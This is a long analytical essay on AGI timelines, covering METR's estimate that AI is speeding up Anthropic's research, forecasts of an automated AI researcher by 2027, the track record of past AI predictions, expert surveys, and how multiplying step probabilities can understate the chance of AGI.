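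METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which did not include the newest models, was 1.7.

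After considering all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could have started it in late 2025, but 80,000 Hours explains that these don't account for how long it has lasted. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. AI's help alone would therefore make the pace about 1.7 times the earlier one.

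METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress in the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in methods, data, or computing power for training and experiments. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

### How far to trust the estimate

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defends this by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR's own staff disagreed about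 how to interpret what they saw.

The size of the acceleration also depends on when the faster progress is assumed to have begun. *Over eight months of progress in two* compares two starting points that Anthropic published in spring 2026. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 index points a year to 28.8. If it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, growth rose 4.3-fold, from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. METR had several more models to work with by October, so its estimate is less sensitive to a single release.

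The index may not measure ability evenly. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares it with a thermometer, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. No test of AI has units like that. A steeper line could mean that AI is improving faster, or that the latest points on the scale are easier to gain.

The indexes also cover different skills. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index contains more coding by agents, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of its range, and that this explains why the two differed on a recent acceleration. Because AI research requires a lot of coding, Anthropic's index is probably the better guide to the feedback loop, but its emphasis on coding makes it a worse guide to general intelligence.

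The rate of progress has nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on Epoch's index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. A new training method may have caused that speedup, and something similar might explain part of the latest acceleration. METR accepts that it may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. It also lists reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

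Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few fully independent contributions. McCandlish describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. A doubled pace achieved by people and AI together therefore doesn't show how quickly research would go without the people, whom a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would have to make unnecessary.

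Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

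Even if the polls were accurate, Anthropic would not be making progress 12 times as fast. Suppose people's work takes up 55% of a research project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the rest. Making the people 12 times as fast would then only double the project's speed.

### Anthropic's own figures

Among other measures of how much its AI contributes, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is a measure of the quantity of code, not its quality.

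Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. For example, if output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of all other work, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

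A reader of Kwa's post described a less favourable case, in which every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half the time, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase in all code would mean engineers were writing a lot of code of little value, perhaps to test product ideas that mostly fail.

By the third quarter, code per engineer had passed 45 times the 2024 level, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. Nothing METR measured grew nearly that much between the two quarters, so the amount of code has become a poor measure of research speed.

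Anthropic has a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. Using ratings from its own models, it estimated this share at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. If the February figure is rounded up to 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 100% in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, reaches 99% in about June 2027.

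Two points are too few to determine which curve is right, and the remaining work may be much harder to automate than either curve implies. Companies are likely to hand easy, well-specified research to AI first and keep the most important decisions for people. Whoever leads the last 5% of the work may also determine what the other 95% achieves.

Anthropic's view of its own progress changed during the autumn. In its August risk report, the company said its models had not reached its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

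On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the one to investors is partly a forecast and should not count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

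Amodei added on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If a new model arrived every three months, the 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 15%, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

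### From a doubled pace to an AI researcher in 2027

The AI Futures Project had already modeled the feedback loop mathematically. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides it into three stages. AI first automates coding, at a date the model originally estimated from METR's time horizons. AI then develops research taste, until it can also choose and interpret experiments. In the last stage, AI systems do the research that improves their successors, and the model calculates whether progress keeps accelerating or slows as ideas become harder to find.

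METR's findings surprised Lifland and colleagues, who calculate that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of a pace that high by November 2026, even with the most aggressive version of their model.

Making AI progress 1.7 times as fast overall is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Better research assistants don't directly speed up the half of progress that *AI 2027* attributed to extra computing power, so the other half, research on methods, has to go 2.4 times as fast.

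The group then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit from each extra index point | July or December 2027 |
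| Use Davidson's simple model, assuming that software can keep improving itself without many more chips | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last estimate moves later if the runs must also match a pace of 1.2 in May, because the model then starts from slower growth. The group relies mainly on these estimates to forecast that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 and to put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%.

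The estimates are less independent than they look, because most of them use the acceleration at Anthropic or the company's own figures. A mistake in either would affect several estimates at once. The mid-2028 estimate depends on self-reports like those METR considers very weak evidence. Davidson's model assumes the feedback that Erdil doubts.

Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate is also a problem because a model that gave less than a 4% chance to what then happened may itself be wrong. In most of the remaining runs, the pace is fast because AI already has good research taste, about equal to that of a median researcher in the middle case. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations in their own tests useful, and human researchers still make Anthropic's most important contributions. If coding help alone speeds up research more than the model assumed, the same pace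 could occur with much worse taste, and the milestone would then be further away. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no strong conclusion.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

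Others were cautious about full automation even before they saw METR's results. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by then at slightly under 30%. METR's *Notes* reports that in February Kwa used a simplified version of the AI Futures Model to predict 99% automation in about 2032.

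METR's findings make the low estimates harder to defend. But they show only that AI already helps a great deal. For AGI to arrive in 2027, AI would also have to take over the judgement that people still provide.

### What six years could contain

About 6.1 years remain until the end of 2032. How much progress they hold, measured in years at the earlier rate, depends on the pace:

| Pace from December 2026 | Years of earlier-rate progress by the end of 2032 |
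|---|---|
| 1x | 6 |
| 1.3x | 8 |
| 2x for two years, then 1x | 8 |
| 2x | 12 |
| 3x | 18 |
| Starts at 2x and doubles every two years | 42 |

For the last row, the pace after t years is 2 × 2^(t/2). Adding this up over T years gives

total = (4 / ln 2) × (2^(T/2) − 1)

which is about 42 when T is 6.1. The pace would reach nearly 17x by the end of 2032, and about half of the 42 years' progress would come after the middle of 2031. The total therefore depends heavily on the pace doubling again and again, which METR has not observed. It has measured roughly one doubling, over one year, at one company.

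Limits on chips and money could also end the acceleration before 2032. If the pace stayed at 2x for two years and then fell back to 1x, the gain would be only two extra years of progress. But a steady 2x, without further doubling, would still fit more than a decade of progress at the earlier pace into the time that remains.

The same arithmetic weakens Bouchard's seven-year premise. A new approach that needs ten years of research at the earlier rate could arrive by the end of 2032 if research averaged 1.6 times that rate. One that needs 20 years would require 3.3 times the rate, and one that needs 50 would require 8.2 times. This holds only if the speed-up applies to the research the new approach needs.

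### Whether the speed-up reaches the missing abilities

Karpathy's forecast shows how much depends on whether the acceleration applies to the problems with agents. In October 2025, he estimated that solving them would take a decade. If research on them has gone 1.9 times as fast since then, about 2.2 years' worth was complete by December 2026. At 2x, the remaining 7.8 years' worth would take until about November 2030. If the acceleration doesn't apply to these problems, his estimate still gives October 2035.

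METR's measurements aren't enough to determine which of these dates is right, because they cover well-specified tasks and METR is less certain how the acceleration affects broader work. Redwood Research estimates that the tasks AI completes half the time are about 20 times longer for software work that is easy and cheap to check than for METR's usual tasks. The author had expected them to be only about four times longer. The gap between AI's ability on easily checked work and on other work can therefore be much larger than experts expect.

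Another result in the same analysis is more favorable to the view that AGI will arrive soon. On randomly selected work inside AI companies, the tasks AI can complete are shorter than on METR's tests by a factor of only two or three, and that gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. If that's right, AI is improving at ordinary research work almost as fast as it is on METR's tests.

AI could also help develop abilities that it lacks. For example, it doesn't need to learn continually to help invent a method for continual learning. It can write the code for hundreds of candidate methods, run them and compare the results, provided researchers have a quick test. One such test would be whether a model can learn a series of new games without forgetting the earlier ones.

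An AI's ability to learn a job over many months is hard to test quickly. Suppose researchers need to see how an agent performs after six months with an employer, and each version of their method depends on what they learned from the last. Eight versions would take four years, however fast AI wrote the code. Shorter tests would save time, but only if success over a week predicted success over six months. Simulated workplaces that run faster than real ones could also help, but they would have to imitate how real jobs change.

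AI companies have an advantage in automating judgement in their own field because they keep records of past experiments. They could ask a model to predict which experiments worked and score its answers immediately. This could turn part of research judgement into a well-specified task. The method would work less well for radically new ideas, because the records contain few of them, and an idea that failed in a small experiment might have worked in a larger one.

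Training of this kind would improve judgement about AI experiments, but not necessarily about how to treat an unusual patient, how to manage a difficult employee or what a customer will want in three years. An AI company could therefore have a Superhuman AI Researcher well before it had TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues expect the first to lead quickly to the second, because thousands of excellent AI researchers could work on the abilities still missing.

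How quickly AI researchers succeeded would depend on what those abilities required. If a better learning algorithm were enough, they might find it within months. If the abilities required years of experience in hospitals, offices and negotiations, the researchers would first have to collect that experience or find a way for AI to learn from much less of it. Learning from less experience is the sample efficiency that sceptics consider essential, and the researchers could work on it using quick tests such as unfamiliar games. The acceleration is therefore most likely to bring AGI before 2033 if better learning on such tests carries over to jobs where results take months to appear.

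## How forecasts have fared and what forecasters say now

Nobody can yet test whether better learning on games will carry over to long jobs, so people often ask forecasters when AGI will arrive. Forecasters have made large mistakes in both directions.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, but by 1985 they could do very little of it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end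 of 2020.

Hinton and Musk saw AI improving quickly at the most visible part of a job and underestimated the rest. Besides reading scans, radiologists carry out procedures and discuss difficult cases with other doctors. Self-driving cars have to handle unusual situations as well as ordinary streets, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

Amodei was wrong by much less. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. According to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's own code in September 2026. The prediction came true a year late, at a company that uses AI far more than most. In January 2026 he said AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). That deadline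 is January 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempted, so this prediction will probably be late too.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions. Of the five settled by September, only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures include Hinton's and Amodei's predictions, along with Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are usually that something will happen by a certain date. Such predictions can fail only by being too early, so the list leaves out people who expected progress to come later than it did.

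### Predictions that came too late

Most recent mistakes about AI's abilities have been of that second kind. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI solved one in September 2026.

The 28-year error was less serious than it sounds, because a median of 2054 did not rule out 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a median 30 years away implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months, so the researchers were still badly surprised.

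Their answers were also inconsistent. The 2023 survey had put AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year later, that date had moved back four years, to about 2054, even though the date for AI to do "all tasks" had moved forward five years, to 2042. The 2024 medians therefore imply that AI will do every task better than people 12 years before it solves such a problem.

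Experts also disagreed with each other. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this at least an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it at most 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Todd, who is on the panel, gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

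In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Some came from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
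| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Annualized revenue of the leading AI companies | Todd: $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Probably less. OpenAI and Anthropic had about $130 billion in late November |

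Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected test scores by adding the same number of points each year, without allowing for repeated doubling. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in one year would reach 12% four years later if it gained two points a year, but 64% if it kept doubling.

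He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months usually took between six and 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code took 18 months to come true.

If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's October forecast of two to three years, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. But nobody has shown that a ratio found for six-month predictions holds for longer ones. Simon's twenty-year forecast is still unfulfilled after more than sixty years.

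Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, found a similar pattern in an older tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Forecasters there underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and research output. They also overestimated economic measures, though to a lesser extent.

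Forecasters have not always underestimated how fast AI abilities would improve. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school essay and folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those dates with events up to 2023 and judged them "just right" overall. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 81% actual).

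### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contained enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated the pace of each measure as a percentage of its pace in the scenario. The overall figure was about 65% in February 2026 and, with more data, about 75% by July.

The overall figure combines results that differ widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, so the authors graded both versions of the curve and found that METR's 80% time horizon was advancing at either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace.

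In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to November 2028. In February the authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The authors' own forecasts have moved as well. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 at the end of that year. In April 2026, Observer told its readers that the authors had moved AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. That same month, they moved their dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) about a year and a half earlier. Their medians for an Automated Coder (AC) show the change in more detail:

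| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change was based partly on new data. METR had published a new set of tasks and tested more models, which led Kokotajlo to think that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, according to the AI Futures Project. At one doubling every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

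In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a harder milestone than AC, arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Less than three months later, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. Under their most aggressive model, the acceleration they inferred from METR's report had less than a 4% chance of happening. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the measures they graded in July were behind the scenario. Both can be true because the first figure describes how much AI helps research at one company, while the second combines public test scores, revenue and other measures.

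### What the revisions say about confidence

The authors deserve credit for publishing their forecasts, grading them and explaining each change. People who never give a date can't be shown to have changed their minds. But the size of the changes matters in deciding how much to trust the latest forecast.

The failed model deserves less trust than it did in August. Suppose someone was 80% confident in it and gave an acceleration this large a 30% chance if the model was wrong. If METR's estimate is right, their confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. The evidence that moved the authors' dates earlier also lowers confidence in one of the tools they use to calculate dates.

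Large revisions are a particular problem for anyone close to certainty. Good forecasters who give many claims a 95% chance will be wrong on 5% of them. Some of those forecasts will later drop to 50%, and half of those should turn out wrong. So at most 10% of the original forecasts can ever drop to 50%, or more than 5% would be wrong.

Anyone who gives AGI by 2032 a 95% chance must therefore be at least 90% sure that nothing in the next six years will lower their estimate to 50%. That is hard to believe when careful forecasters moved their median dates later by almost three years in 2025, then earlier by years in 2026. The same reasoning applies to Bouchard. If 0.1% is the right probability, there is at most a 1% chance that new evidence will ever justify raising it to 10%.

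The November revisions are also not independent of one another. Most were reactions to the same METR report, and Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world in which many know each other.

### Current forecasts

Surveys reach people outside that circle, but most of the available ones are older than the results of autumn 2026.

| Date | Sample | Question | Result | Before autumn 2026? |
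|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | When AI can do "all tasks" and "all occupations" | 50% by 2047 and by 2116 | Yes |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | The same | 50% by 2042 and by 2098 | Yes |
| March 2025 (published) | 475 respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | Whether scaling current approaches will produce AGI | 76% thought it unlikely | Yes |
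| January 2026 (date doubtful) | Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters | When AGI will arrive | 10% by 2026, 50% by 2041 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Metaculus, nearly 2,000 forecasts | When AI will pass four tests, including one of robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Yes |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP's experts and superforecasters | When most of the panel will agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100. If so, the median is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters | Yes |
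| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers polled by Cybernews | When AGI will arrive | 22.3% say it exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% in three to five | No |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | When TED-AI will arrive, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | No |

In the longest series of surveys, by AI Impacts, the median forecast for "all tasks" was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The most recent survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, invited people who had published in leading journals and conferences, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who study AI may also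 be unusually optimistic about it. These two biases could partly cancel out.

The AAAI question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, though people often cite the result to argue for a late date. In a Cybernews poll that also asked about timing, 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech, and 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% therefore gave both answers. With only 103 respondents, the poll is a weak guide to what the whole field thinks.

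Samotsvety's figures come from ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), which dates them to January 2026, but they may be older. In 2023 the same team gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and that forecast would fit on the same curve as these figures.

In 2020, Metaculus's median forecast put AGI about 50 years away. The forecast date then moved much closer, but it slipped by two years in the year ending February 2026. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition of AGI too strict, because it requires robotic skills that most intellectual work doesn't need, and too loose, because an AI could meet it without being able to work on a long project or have a new scientific idea.

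The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives before 2100. They gave an 80% chance that it will arrive before 2100, so their overall chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%, and by 2032 it must be lower. Their overall median is about 2057, compared with a conditional median of 2050.

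The panel would probably give earlier dates now. When the survey opened in April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. The experts expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months since May, it passed eight hours in October.

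### Why wording moves dates by decades

In the 2024 survey, changing "all tasks" to "all occupations" moved the median by 56 years. One explanation is that the answer to a question about "all" of something depends on the hardest case a person thinks of. A respondent might expect machines to do 99 of 100 jobs by 2045 but to become convincing priests only in 2100. If they think of priests when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, their two answers will be 55 years apart. 80,000 Hours gives priests as a possible example, but also suggests that respondents may not have thought carefully.

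Medians are also very sensitive to small changes in probability when the date is far away. Suppose one person gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, and another gives it 3%. Their medians are 34 and 23 years away, but they put the chance of AGI within six years at 11% and 17%. A slight change in the wording of a survey question can easily move someone from 2% to 3%. Two surveys whose medians are far apart may therefore disagree much less about 2032.

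Researchers add some uncertainty when they combine the answers. Each person in the AI Impacts surveys gives three points, such as a 10% chance by one year, 50% by another and 90% by a third. The researchers then choose a type of curve to draw through those points and decide how to average thousands of curves. AI Impacts says both steps require judgement.

A survey can measure something other than what readers think it does. LEAP asked its members what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But somebody who was sure that progress would be moderate, and that 23% of the panel would still call it rapid, would also answer 23%. The institute corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*, after the blogger titotal and others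 explained the mistake.

The AGI question in the spring 2026 survey has a milder version of this problem. The forecast is for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so it includes any time the panel spends arguing about it. The panel's definition of AGI is also much stricter than the one in the Cybernews poll, which probably explains much of the gap between the two results.

### Predicting test scores and predicting AGI

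Forecasters' accuracy about recent progress gives little help in choosing between their dates for AGI. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, who tend to give early dates, had come closest to the truth about recent progress. But in Epoch AI's 2025 forecasts, people who expected AGI soon predicted test scores about as accurately as people who expected it much later.

This makes sense because a forecaster predicting next year's FrontierMath score can extend the trend in past scores and find out within months whether that worked, but nobody knows what score would be enough for AGI or whether any test measures the important abilities. Someone could predict every score correctly up to 2030 and still be wrong about whether the resulting systems can learn a job.

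People who are good at other kinds of forecasting also disagree about when AGI will arrive. In 2022, superforecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety gave it the same chance of arriving by about 2029, under the same definition. Both groups had excellent records of forecasting current events. Samotsvety knew more about AI, but its members may also have joined because they already thought AI was important.

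A series of correct or mistaken forecasts may also provide less evidence than it seems to, because when a new model is better than expected, its scores in mathematics and programming tend to rise together. Todd's low forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were therefore closer to one mistake than two. They are good evidence that he underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks whose answers software can check. They are much weaker evidence about abilities such as judgement and learning on the job, for which almost nobody has made a forecast that can be scored.

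## How obstacles translate into a probability

No forecasts of how well AI will exercise judgement or learn on the job have been scored, so forecasters have to reason from the obstacles themselves. An unsolved problem might take one year or fifty to solve, so the existence of important unsolved problems doesn't by itself make AGI by 2032 improbable, though sceptics often assume it does. One way to argue that it is improbable is to list everything that has to go right, give each item a probability and multiply them.

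### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used this method in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* to estimate a 0.4% chance. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges put the chance between 10% and 45%.

| Step | Probability by 2043, if the earlier steps succeed |
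|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay, for example by warning of danger | 90% |
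| War does not delay it past 2043 | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This rule is a theorem, so nobody disputes the multiplication. People dispute the numbers, and whether every step is really necessary.

The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that the computers of 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve by at most a hundredfold in 15 years. But they also thought AGI might need anywhere from 10,000 times less computation than a brain to 10,000 times more, which left some chance that it would be cheap enough.

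Their definition requires much more than matching people at intellectual work. "Transformative AGI" has to do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical ones, at or below human cost, and be used on a large scale. An AI as intelligent as a person would not count if it needed enormous computing power. Sanders has said he expects AGI to arrive quite some time before transformative AGI.

Removing the steps about running costs, robots and mass production raises the estimate from 0.4% to 9%. The 9% is rough because the authors estimated the other steps with the stricter goal in mind. It also covers 11 more years than a forecast for 2032. Still, the original estimate is so low mostly because it includes requirements that AGI doesn't have to meet.

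The result also depends heavily on the number of steps and on how confident the forecaster is about each one:

| Probability of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

If one person gives each of ten steps a 60% chance of success and another gives each step 90%, both think that every step will probably succeed. But when they multiply the ten probabilities together, their results differ by a factor of nearly 60.

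Bouchard's list of six unsolved problems can be turned into a probability by multiplying the chances of solving each one, though she did not calculate her own figure this way. If researchers have a 32% chance of solving each one by 2032, and all six are necessary and independent, the chance of solving them all is 0.1%. At 70% each, it is 12%.

### Why the product can be too low

The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, gives three reasons why this method tends to produce probabilities that are too low. His example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at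 74%.

One reason is that people fail to update enough when they imagine the earlier steps succeeding. After winning four stages, Trump was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had pictured in August. The same could be true of research problems. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI research speeds up greatly. If it does, each of Bouchard's six problems has a 90% chance of being solved by 2032; otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Each problem then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six probabilities gives a 1.6% chance that all are solved. The correct answer is 27%, because the problems tend to be solved together or not at all. Once the first five are solved, the sixth has about a 90% chance.

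Forecasters also leave out alternative routes to AGI. A step belongs in the product only if AGI is impossible without it, and many apparent requirements can substitute for one another. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the need for chips. Agents that keep good notes already get around part of the continual learning problem, so solving it may not be a separate step either. A critic of the 0.4% estimate compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. That calculation gives about 3%, when the correct answer can be 50%.

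The third reason is that people avoid giving very high probabilities, which sound overconfident. But the markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages required probabilities of something like 90% and 80%. Someone who never goes above 80% can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps.

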